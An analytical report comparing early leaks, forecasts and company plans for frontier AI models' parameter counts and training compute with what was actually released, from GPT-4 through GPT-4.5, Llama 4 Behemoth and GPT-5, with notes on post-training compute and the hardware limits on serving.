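| Active parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion (leak) | 1.6 times |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 13 trillion (leak) | 43 times |
| Training compute | 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs (estimate) | 67 times |

If the leak is right, nearly all the extra compute went into processing more text. The drift ratios below compare the early figures with the released GPT-4, matched by product name. For Altman's remark, the planned figure is GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, because "not much larger" has no exact value.

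| Early figure | Planned | Released | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman, August 2021 | 100 trillion parameters | 1.8 trillion total (leak) | 0.018 |
| Altman, September 2021 | About 175 billion parameters | 1.8 trillion total (leak) | 10 |
| Altman, September 2021 | About 175 billion parameters | 280 billion active (leak) | 1.6 |
| Altman, September 2021 | "Significantly more" compute than GPT-3 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs (estimate) | No ratio, but the direction was right |

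Feldman's figure was 56 times too high. Altman's was ten times too low for total parameters but nearly right for active ones. GPT-3 is a dense model, so its total and active counts are the same, and it is unclear from the notes which count Altman meant when he compared GPT-4 with it. The active count fits better with his remark about compute. The January 2023 denial gave no figure, so no ratio can be calculated for it.

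### Why the guesses were wrong

Even a simple extrapolation would have given much less than 100 trillion parameters. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion and GPT-3 had 117 times as many, so another increase by the same factor would give about 20 trillion. Members of an internet forum made a similar extrapolation in a poll, *How many parameters will GPT-4 have*, by drawing exponential curves through GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

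Such curves assume that developers will keep using extra compute mainly to increase size. The 2020 scaling law implied that they should, and the largest models of 2021 seemed to confirm this. *Trillions of Parameters*, a 2021 review, lists Google's Switch Transformer at 1.6 trillion parameters and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's WuDao 2.0 at 1.75 trillion. Both were mixture-of-experts models, so their totals were a poor guide to compute. WuDao 2.0 had nearly the same total as the leaks give for GPT-4, which came out two years later. The Chinchilla results were published only in March 2022, within months of GPT-4's training run. Altman had talked of using more compute without many more parameters half a year before those results, so OpenAI had probably reached a similar view independently.

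The computing requirements gave reason to doubt the rumour. Training a dense model of 100 trillion parameters on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10^26 FLOPs, about nine times the estimate for GPT-4, and the model would be badly undertrained. Under the 2020 scaling law, 100 trillion parameters is the best size for a model trained with about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOPs, or 6,000 times GPT-3's training compute. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill the memory of 2,500 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100 chips.

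Patel and Wong argue that the cost of running the model constrained OpenAI more than the cost of training it. To produce a token, the chips must read every active parameter from memory. A chatbot has to generate text at least as fast as people read, which they put at 8 to 33 tokens per second. By their calculation, a server with eight H100 chips can't run a dense trillion-parameter model at 33 tokens per second, and the practical limit is around 300 billion parameters. GPT-4's leaked mixture-of-experts design stayed just under that limit, with 280 billion active parameters.

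After the release, people who knew the sizing rules underestimated GPT-4's total parameter count. In *GPT-4 Specs*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, one participant used Epoch AI's compute estimate and the Chinchilla rule to estimate about 400 billion parameters, with a range of 100 billion to 1 trillion. Another assumed that GPT-4 ran on a single server with eight A100s, which would limit it to 343 billion. According to the leak, it runs on 128 chips. Both estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of the leaked active parameter count but less than a quarter of the leaked total.

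### Would compute trends have done better?

Two well-known studies measured the growth of training compute. Amodei and Hernandez (2018), in OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, found that the compute of the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, found a doubling time of about 6 months for models in general since 2010, and about 10 months for a separate group of especially large ones. The table shows each trend extended over the 34 months between the GPT-3 paper and GPT-4's release, alongside two extrapolations of parameter count.

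| Method | Forecast for GPT-4 | Released figure | Released ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 20 trillion parameters | 1.8 trillion total (leak) | 0.09 |
| Repeat the average jump from GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 6.8 trillion parameters | 1.8 trillion total (leak) | 0.27 |
| Compute doubles every 3.4 months | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOPs | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs (estimate) | 0.07 |
| Compute doubles every 6 months | 1.6 × 10^25 FLOPs | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs (estimate) | 1.3 |
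| Compute doubles every 10 months | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs (estimate) | 6 |

The 6-month trend comes remarkably close to the estimate, but a forecaster would have needed hindsight to choose it. GPT-3 was among the largest models of its time, so a forecaster in 2022 could reasonably have used the 10-month trend and ended up six times too low. The 3.4-month trend was no more accurate than assuming the last jump in parameters would repeat. It also makes the 100-trillion rumour look less absurd, because its forecast would have been enough compute to train a dense model of that size on 300 billion tokens. The results also depend on the end date. If the 6-month trend stops in August 2022, around the end of GPT-4's training, it gives 7 × 10^24, a third of the estimate.

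Compute trends therefore had an advantage only for someone who picked the right one. Their forecasts were also easier to convert into a parameter count. Under the Chinchilla rule, 1.6 × 10^25 FLOPs corresponds to about 365 billion parameters, which is 1.3 times the leaked count of active parameters. No such rule would have produced the total of 1.8 trillion, because that depends on how many experts OpenAI chose to store.

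### Questions on forecasting platforms

*How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, opened on 19 January 2022. It resolved in October 2023 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same value as Epoch AI's estimate. The final median was 1.3 × 10^25, with half of the predicted probability between 4.9 × 10^24 and 2.9 × 10^25. Users could revise their answers after GPT-4 came out, so the closeness of the final forecast isn't evidence of what they expected beforehand.

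The questions about parameters never got an answer. Metaculus' *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released)* drew 110 forecasters, whose median was 3.6 trillion, twice the leaked total, with the middle half of the probability between 1.4 and 8.9 trillion. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous. In January 2025 it did the same with *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* (RyanBeck, 2022), which had opened on 29 December 2022. The final median there was 1.765 trillion, almost exactly Hotz's figure, so the forecasters had presumably copied the leak. Polymarket, a betting site, opened a market on the parameter count about a month before the release, and Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reported that it had the same problem, because OpenAI had not disclosed the count.

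Barnett (2022) asked a second compute question, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*. It opened on 29 November 2022 and closed as ambiguous at the start of 2025, although Metaculus had settled Tamay's question on nearly the same quantity more than a year before. The final median forecast was 3.9 × 10^24, less than a fifth of the answer Metaculus had already accepted for Tamay's question. Only 24 people took part, and most had probably stopped updating their forecasts long before the question closed.

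## Larger models that were renamed, delayed or not released, 2023 to 2025

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI's rivals were already planning models to match or exceed it, and OpenAI was working on a successor by the end of the year. OpenAI released its next very large model as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5. Meta trained a model with nearly 2 trillion parameters and shelved it, and Anthropic said it would release Claude 3.5 Opus but never did. The companies disclosed few model sizes, so most of the changes are visible in names and dates, and a drift ratio can be calculated for few of these plans.

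### Anthropic's compute target of 2023

In April 2023 TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck that Anthropic had prepared for investors. According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic planned to spend a billion dollars building a model called "Claude-next" within 18 months. The model was meant to be ten times more powerful than AI at the time, and Anthropic estimated that it would need 10^25 FLOPs and tens of thousands of GPUs.

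The number of chips fits the compute, since 20,000 A100s would do 10^25 FLOPs in about 50 days at the 117 trillion FLOPs per second per chip that EleutherAI achieved. The run would take about 24 million GPU-hours, or roughly $50 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour, so some 95% of the $1 billion budget must have been for experiments, staff, data or further models. GPT-4, which had come out a month earlier, had used about twice as much compute as this target by Epoch AI's estimate, although AIwire thought the planned model looked larger than any that existed.

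Anthropic never released a model called Claude-next. It also hasn't published the compute of the models it released before the 18 months ended in October 2024, so a drift ratio can't be calculated. The available upper limits suggest that its compute grew slowly. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at less than three times GPT-4's compute, or at most about six times the figure in the pitch deck. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOPs, and many of them far less.

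### Orion, the model that became GPT-4.5

OpenAI never announced a size for GPT-5. On 14 April 2023 Altman said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the company was not training it and would not for some time, according to Wikipedia. In November he told the Financial Times that work on it had begun. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT. The same increase would have put GPT-5 at about 2 × 10^27 FLOPs.

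On 20 December 2024 The Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that the GPT-5 project, code-named Orion, was in trouble. The project was more than 18 months old, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model by mid-2024, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. OpenAI had carried out at least two large training runs, each lasting months. According to ITdaily's summary of the report, the first run went more slowly than planned, and the model was better than its predecessors but not by enough to justify its cost. People Matters, citing the same report, wrote that a six-month run could cost around half a billion dollars. Epoch AI's figures are somewhat lower. It uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining in a worked example, and elsewhere expects a training cost slightly below $500 million.

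Altman confirmed part of this account on 12 February 2025, when he wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI would next ship GPT-4.5, "the model we called Orion internally". He gave the name GPT-5 to a future system that would combine several of OpenAI's technologies, including its reasoning model o3. OpenAI doesn't seem to have said publicly that Orion was meant to be GPT-5. That claim comes from The Wall Street Journal and from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that Orion was "intended to become GPT-5" and that the effort "failed to produce a better model". The two outlets may have relied on some of the same sources, but Altman's post confirmed that they had the code name right, and Epoch AI also considers it likely that GPT-4.5 was an attempt at GPT-5.

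OpenAI presented GPT-4.5 as a success. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz just before the release that the model was at the next order of magnitude and proved that scaling still worked. Glenn Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a conversation in which OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, also described the aim as "another 10x jump". A tenfold increase is half of a hundredfold one on a logarithmic scale, so the number 4.5 fits OpenAI's habit of adding one to the version number for each hundredfold increase.

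If OpenAI planned to use ten times GPT-4's compute and did so, the drift ratio by training run is about 1. OpenAI staff gave both the planned and achieved figures after the run, and neither is in FLOPs. Measured against the hundredfold trend, the ratio is about 0.1. It is unclear which of the reported runs produced the released model, and any other run counts as development compute.

GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025, about eight months after Microsoft had reportedly expected GPT-5 to arrive. OpenAI removed it from its API on 14 July and from the ordinary paid version of ChatGPT on 7 August, the day it released GPT-5, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-4.5*.

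### Claude 3.5 Opus

In 2024 Anthropic sold its models in three sizes, which were, from smallest to largest, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. That June it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and announced that Claude 3.5 Opus would follow later that year. It gave no parameter count for either. The newsletter Understanding AI cites a Bloomberg report that the timetable for Opus was slipping. Anthropic did not release Claude 3.5 Opus that year, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Outsiders don't know whether Claude Opus 4 came from the training run for Claude 3.5 Opus.

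Some journalists took the delay as a sign that larger models had stopped improving. *Scaling Laws* (Dylan Patel, Nishball and colleagues, 2024) reported instead that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had improved as much as expected for its scale, and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to improve Sonnet. Opus generated synthetic data (training examples written by a model) and helped with reward modelling, in which one model scores another's answers so that training can strengthen the good ones. The result was the improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, which cost about as much to run as the original.

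Patel and colleagues name no source for this account, and they wrote the article partly to rebut the claim that scaling had failed. Kaplan's disclosures of December 2026 support one part of the account. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its October revision have almost the same pretraining loss, so the improvement must have come mostly from later training. This is what one would expect if Opus was the teacher, but it doesn't show that it was. The drift ratio can't be calculated without a planned or a released figure, and Claude 3.5 Opus counts as a dropped model.

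### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta gave much more detail about its own large model. In Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April 2025, the company released two mixture-of-experts models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth, which was still training. The figures for Behemoth are a launch configuration that Meta itself announced:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Status in April 2025 |
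|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | Released |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | Released |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | Still training |

Meta also disclosed that it was pretraining Behemoth on 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion FLOPs per second each, and that the Llama 4 training mixture held more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth processed 30 trillion tokens once, the rule of 6 gives 5.2 × 10^25 FLOPs, which its cluster could do in about 48 days without interruptions. That total is 2.5 times the estimate for GPT-4 but only 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with more active parameters. Epoch AI estimates Behemoth's compute at more than three times GPT-4's. To reach that in pretraining alone, Behemoth would have had to process over 36 trillion tokens, which is consistent with Meta's figure of more than 30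 trillion.

Meta never publicly committed to a release date for Behemoth. The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by Fortune (2025), reported that by mid-May Meta had internally delayed the release to June and then to "fall or later" because its engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Meta did not comment. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal performance, and that testing had stopped after the company announced a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Analytics India Magazine, which recounts the report, adds that Meta was considering a closed model instead.

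Meta did not release Behemoth after that. Lockwood lists it as aborted in *Llama 4*, though Meta doesn't appear to have announced that it cancelled the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the new unit introduced Meta's next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, a year after Llama 4. *Life After Llama* describes the change from the Llama models, which anyone could download, to a closed model. Behemoth's parameter count probably didn't change during training, so the plan was accurate about the run but wrong about the release. Meta always presented Behemoth and Maverick as separate Llama 4 models, so the drift ratios from comparing them, 0.2 for total parameters and 0.06 for active ones, don't show that a planned model shrank.

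### Olympus, MAI-1 and Inflection

Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported in November 2023 that Amazon was training a model code-named Olympus with 2 trillion parameters. In December 2024 Amazon announced a family of models called Nova without disclosing their sizes. It is unclear whether any of them came from the Olympus run. Amazon promoted the largest, Nova Premier, partly as a teacher for smaller models.

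The Information reported in May 2024 that Microsoft was training MAI-1, with about 500 billion parameters. Microsoft released MAI-1-preview in August 2025 and disclosed that it was a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 15,000 H100s, but gave no parameter count. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, gives 962 billion total and 34.7 billion active parameters for a later model. These are 1.9 and 0.07 times the 500 billion reported in 2024, but neither ratio is a good measure of drift, because this was a new model trained from scratch two years later. The model processed 33.6 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning, which comes to 7 × 10^24 FLOPs, a third of the estimate for GPT-4.

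In September 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who led the start-up Inflection, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that within 18 months the company would be training models 100 times larger than the frontier models of the day. If he meant training compute and was comparing with GPT-4, that would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOPs. Inflection had announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which would have needed more than seven years for such a run at 40% utilisation. The company said its next model, Inflection-2, used about 10^25 FLOPs. In March 2024 Suleyman and most of the staff moved to Microsoft, and Inflection never released a model of the size he had described.

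| Planned model | Planned figure | Kind of figure | Outcome | Drift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-next | 10^25 FLOPs | Investor document, leaked April 2023 | No model of that name | None |
| Inflection's next models | 100 times the frontier | Announced target, September 2023 | Not built | None |
| Olympus | 2 trillion parameters | Leak, November 2023 | Possibly Nova, sizes undisclosed | None |
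| MAI-1 | About 500 billion parameters | Leak, May 2024 | MAI-1-preview, size undisclosed | None |
| Claude 3.5 Opus | Release in 2024, no size | Announced target, June 2024 | Not released | None |
| Orion | 10 times GPT-4's compute | Staff accounts, 2025 | Released as GPT-4.5 | About 1 by run |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion active parameters | Launch configuration, April 2025 | Reportedly trained, not released | None |

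### Why the plans changed

Some of the reported causes are better supported than others. Companies rarely explain why they dropped a model, so the least flattering explanations come almost entirely from anonymous sources.

| Cause | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Too little improvement for the cost | Orion | Anonymous sources |
| Too little improvement for the cost | Behemoth | Anonymous sources; Meta did not comment |
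| Slow or faulty run | Orion's first run | Anonymous sources |
| Slow or faulty run | Llama 4 models | Rumour |
| Serving cost | GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's published prices |
| Serving cost | Claude 3.5 Opus | Patel and colleagues, no source named |
| Use as a teacher | Behemoth | Meta's statement |
| Use as a teacher | Claude 3.5 Opus | Patel and colleagues, no source named |
| Commercial timing | GPT-5 | Epoch AI's inference |

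The Information, as quoted by Understanding AI, reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. A smaller gain was partly to be expected, because the increase in compute was also smaller. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Orion used about 10 times as much as GPT-4. If capability rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, a tenfold increase should bring only about 55% of the gain from a 67-fold increase. The Information also reported, according to The Decoder, that changes to pretraining that worked on small models stopped working on larger ones. In that case, Orion would have fallen short of OpenAI's forecasts.

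Large training runs can have faults that engineers notice late or never. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026) describes one that may have affected Llama 4. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores how well each token suits each expert. If each token goes to its best experts, some experts get far more work than others. Developers can balance the load during training by instead assigning each expert the tokens that suit it best. But then a token's place with an expert can depend on later tokens, so the model learns partly from information it won't have when it generates text for a user. Patel reports a rumour that this is why Llama 4 was disappointing, but offers no evidence. The rumour is about Llama 4 in general, so it could explain Behemoth's troubles only if Meta used the same method there.

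According to the same notes, GPT-4's training also had a fault, a rounding error that made it slow at first. The chips were adding many small numbers in a 16-bit format that becomes less precise as the total grows, so eventually further additions had no effect. OpenAI evidently found the error and finished the model.

**Serving cost.** Behemoth has 17 times as many active parameters as Maverick, so running it would take about 17 times the arithmetic per token. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5. Lockwood compares this with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, which makes GPT-4.5 15 times as expensive for input and 10 times for output. Fortune (2025) reported ratios of 15 to 30, which imply that GPT-4o's prices were $2.50 and $10 by then. Prices include a profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to cost, but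 a gap that large is hard to explain without a much bigger model.

Microsoft AI planned from the start to make its 2026 model more compact for heavy use. It therefore trained the model on nearly 1,000 tokens per active parameter, several times the 100 to 200 that it considers close to compute-optimal for such a design.

**Use as a teacher.** Meta trained Maverick alongside Behemoth, a method it calls codistillation. For each token, Maverick learned from both the correct next word and the probabilities that Behemoth assigned to all the possible next words. Behemoth already computed those probabilities for its own training, so for most of the data Maverick got them with almost no extra computation. Meta could use Behemoth this way without releasing it, but that doesn't explain why Meta held the model back. In April 2025, with Maverick finished, Meta still described Behemoth as a model that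 it was not "yet" releasing. Patel and colleagues argue that teaching did contribute to the decision not to release Claude 3.5 Opus, because once Sonnet had learned from Opus, few customers would have had reason to pay for the more expensive model.

Epoch AI argues that competition pushed OpenAI towards a smaller GPT-5. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, people had been expecting a GPT-5 since as early as November 2023, and post-training a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time and experiments than OpenAI could manage. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, thinks OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that from its perspective this was "a big disaster". His view, given in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the AI publication Transformer, is an inference and not an OpenAI statement.

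### Falling returns, or a shortage of chips

By the end of 2024 many commentators had concluded that pretraining was reaching its limits. In 2023 Bill Gates had predicted a plateau, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had long argued that large language models would reach one, as The Decoder notes. The Wall Street Journal's report on Orion suggested that there might not be enough data in the world to make Orion smart enough. Patel and colleagues reject the idea that scaling is over, but they acknowledge that developers have used up sources such as textbooks, and that models with a trillion parameters were by then training on fewer tokens than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. They expect video and synthetic data to make up the difference.

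Others attribute the same events to limited hardware. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOPs would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more. Scaling up from GPT-4 gives a larger number. According to a leaked account, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Using a hundred times as much compute over the same period would take about 800,000 H100s, which are about three times as fast. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute, and to run experiments.

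Tootoonchian explained that OpenAI also had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one was large enough. Raising compute a hundredfold every two years requires capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years would still require capacity to grow nearly fivefold each year.

Post-training had also not caught up with the largest models. Meta had to discard 95% of its fine-tuning examples for Behemoth, compared with about 50% for smaller models, and rebuild its reinforcement learning software to handle 2 trillion parameters. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without training it to reason at length before answering, and *Introducing GPT-4.5* described pretraining and reasoning as complementary ways to scale. Improving reasoning methods took much less compute on small models, so a company with limited chips had good reason to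 start there. In August 2025, while raising money for more compute, Altman told Fortune (2025) that scaling laws "absolutely" still held and that further gains would take an "eyewatering amount of compute".

Evidence from 2026 favours the hardware explanation, at least at OpenAI. Late that year, the company published the pretraining loss of its models over time. According to TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except that it was lower for GPT-4.5, and then improved greatly from GPT-5.3 onwards. If pretraining had run out of gains in 2024, the later models should not have improved so much. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it measured the loss on a small amount of text.

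This history is consistent with reports that Orion, released as GPT-4.5, disappointed OpenAI. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any earlier OpenAI model, so its extra compute did improve the ability that scaling laws measure. But customers were paying at least ten times GPT-4o's price for it, and OpenAI needed its chips for other things.

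## GPT-5 and the move of compute to post-training, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, a little over five months after GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-5 took about 5 × 10^25 FLOPs, 2.4 times its estimate for GPT-4. The hundredfold increases of earlier generations implied 2 × 10^27 FLOPs, so the drift ratio is about 0.02. GPT-5 probably also used less compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT to use less than its immediate predecessor.

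OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-5 or GPT-4.5. The clearest public sign that GPT-5 is the smaller model is its price. At launch OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for it, a fifteenth of the price of GPT-4.5. Price is a clue to the number of active parameters, but compute also depends on how much text the model processes in training. By the rule of 6, a model with 250 billion active parameters would use 4.5 × 10^25 FLOPs on 30 trillion tokens and 4.5 × 10^26 on 300 trillion. The first figure is more likely, because OpenAI would have needed a great deal of repeated or synthetic text to reach the second, but the price doesn't rule the second out.

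### Why OpenAI chose a smaller run

In September 2025 Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had focused on post-training because it gave more improvement per FLOP. In its illustration, a model takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training, so tripling the pretraining costs another $400 million and tripling the post-training another $4 million. From about September 2024, when developers learned to train models to reason at length, tripling post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining about tenfold without losing performance, so that $22 million of training could do what had taken $202 million. It warns that this estimate is rough and based on limited data, and that the saving varies by benchmark.

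This explains why OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but according to Epoch AI, that would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that people have to design and collect. It also needs many trial runs, each of which takes more time and compute with a larger model. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI probably scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

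Epoch AI treats the cost of serving users as a minor factor because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, that is, trained a smaller model to imitate it. This is not a strong reason to discount cost, because OpenAI would have had to finish post-training the large model before distilling it, and Epoch AI itself argues that OpenAI lacked the time.

Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5 did. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and projects $9 billion for 2025. GPT-5 broke the trend of rising training compute, but development compute probably kept rising.

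### Rebuilding the estimate

If post-training uses a fraction r of the compute used in pretraining, then

training compute = pretraining compute × (1 + r)

OpenAI's published loss curves suggest that its pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so GPT-4o, its standard model of 2024, is a reasonable stand-in for GPT-5's pretraining. Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs. To reach 5 × 10^25, r has to be about 0.32, so post-training would have used about a third as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI may have used different inputs, so this calculation only roughly indicates what its estimate assumes.

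The last column below shows when OpenAI would have reached each ratio if it had started at 1% in September 2024 and increased post-training compute tenfold every four months. Epoch AI cites that growth rate from one estimate.

| Post-training ÷ pretraining | GPT-5's training compute (FLOPs) | Reached at tenfold growth every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8 × 10^25 | September 2024 |
| 0.1 | 4.2 × 10^25 | January 2025 |
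| 0.32 | 5.0 × 10^25 | March 2025 |
| 1 | 7.6 × 10^25 | May 2025 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | June 2025 |
| 5.6 | 2.5 × 10^26 | August 2025 |

Total training compute changes little until the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute passes about 0.3, then rises steeply. If the tenfold growth had continued until GPT-5's release, post-training would have used more than five times as much compute as pretraining. The estimate of 5 × 10^25 therefore assumes that OpenAI scaled much more slowly, which fits Epoch AI's view that experiments and data limited it.

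Whether GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 depends on the figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list of large models gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOPs, apparently inferred from benchmark scores. For a separate study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the GPT-4.5 run occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which at 40% utilisation gives between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOPs. This range includes 2.1 × 10^26, or ten times the estimate for GPT-4, which is the increase that OpenAI staff described. The hardware range is probably the better guide, because an estimate based on benchmark scores would be too low if the model scored worse than its size suggested.

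If the benchmark-based estimate of GPT-4.5's compute is right, GPT-5 used more compute than GPT-4.5 if r was above 0.7. If GPT-4.5 instead used 2.1 × 10^26 FLOPs, r would have to be above 4.5. The figure for GPT-4o is also uncertain. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models of known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2. An error of up to that size in the GPT-4o figure would put GPT-5 between 2.3 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 FLOPs, even if r was exactly 0.32.

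### What a pretraining budget no longer settles

When post-training took 1% of the compute, the planned pretraining compute was close to the total. Now a developer can follow its pretraining plan exactly and still use two or three times the planned compute. If the planned figure covers only pretraining and the released figure covers all training, the drift ratio is 1 + r, where r is the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute. For GPT-5, that gives 1.3 on the assumptions above.

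Developers can also build several products on similar pretraining. The Chinese news site IT之家 (ITHome) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, although o3 is far more capable. A leaked plan for the pretraining run would have been equally accurate for all three, but would have revealed little about the compute OpenAI later added to each.

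Hardware figures are also harder to convert into FLOPs. A chip generating attempts for reinforcement learning spends much of its time waiting for memory, so it does less arithmetic per hour than in pretraining. Suppose it does a quarter as much, which is only a rough guess, and a company gives each stage the same number of chip-hours. Post-training then adds 25% to the pretraining FLOPs. An outsider who applied the pretraining speed to both stages would overestimate the total by 60%.

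Synthetic data raises a different problem, which is whose compute to count. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* notes a hint from Patel and colleagues that OpenAI was using Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, to write training data for smaller models and to judge their output. If GPT-5 was one of those models, its training compute could be any of these:

| What counts towards GPT-5 | FLOPs |
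|---|---|
| GPT-5's own training | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Also the compute used to write the synthetic data | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Also all of GPT-4.5's training | 2.6 × 10^26 |

The second row assumes a teacher with a trillion active parameters that generated a trillion tokens, at 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. The third row adds 2.1 × 10^26 FLOPs for GPT-4.5, so by that count GPT-5 necessarily used more compute than GPT-4.5. The definition of training compute used here includes the second row but not the compute added in the third.

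The best-known case of using a large model to train a smaller one is disputed. Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's list of large models quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not trained "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". Both accounts can be true if Amodei meant the original June 2024 version, since Patel and colleagues were describing the October revision. If he meant both versions, one account is wrong, and Amodei was in a better position to know.

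### Chip memory and the size of a model

A chip can only work on parameters that it can read quickly, so developers keep the whole model in the fast memory attached to the chips. This includes all the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, because a server handles tokens from many users at once, and together those tokens need nearly all the experts at every step. The memory also has to hold a running record of each user's conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

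If the model is too big for one server, developers can place its first layers on one machine and its later layers on the next. Each token then passes through the machines in turn, and the delays add up. Let t be the time a machine takes to read all its memory once, and suppose that half of the memory holds parameters and half holds conversations. With N machines in a row, reading the parameters takes N × t/2. Each machine works on only one Nth of its conversations at a time, so reading those takes t/2 in all. One step takes

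(N + 1) × t / 2

If a company wants 80 tokens per second for each user and can get three tokens from each step by having a small model draft ahead, each step can take at most 37.5 milliseconds, which limits N. The table applies this limit to five Nvidia systems, assuming half a byte per parameter.

| System | Fast memory | Time to read it once | Most machines in a row | Largest model (total parameters) |
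|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 0.64 terabytes | 24 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| Server with 8 H200s | 1.1 terabytes | 29 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| Rack with 72 GB200 chips | 13.8 terabytes | 24 ms | 2 | 28 trillion |
| Rack with 72 GB300 chips | 20.7 terabytes | 36 ms | 1 | 21 trillion |
| Rack with 72 Vera Rubin chips | 20.7 terabytes | 13 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |

The jump of about twentyfold from the H100 server to the GB200 rack comes mainly from Nvidia's wiring, which connects 72 chips closely enough to work as a single machine, compared with eight in the older servers. More memory alone does not always help. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200 but reads it no faster, so its limit at this speed is lower.

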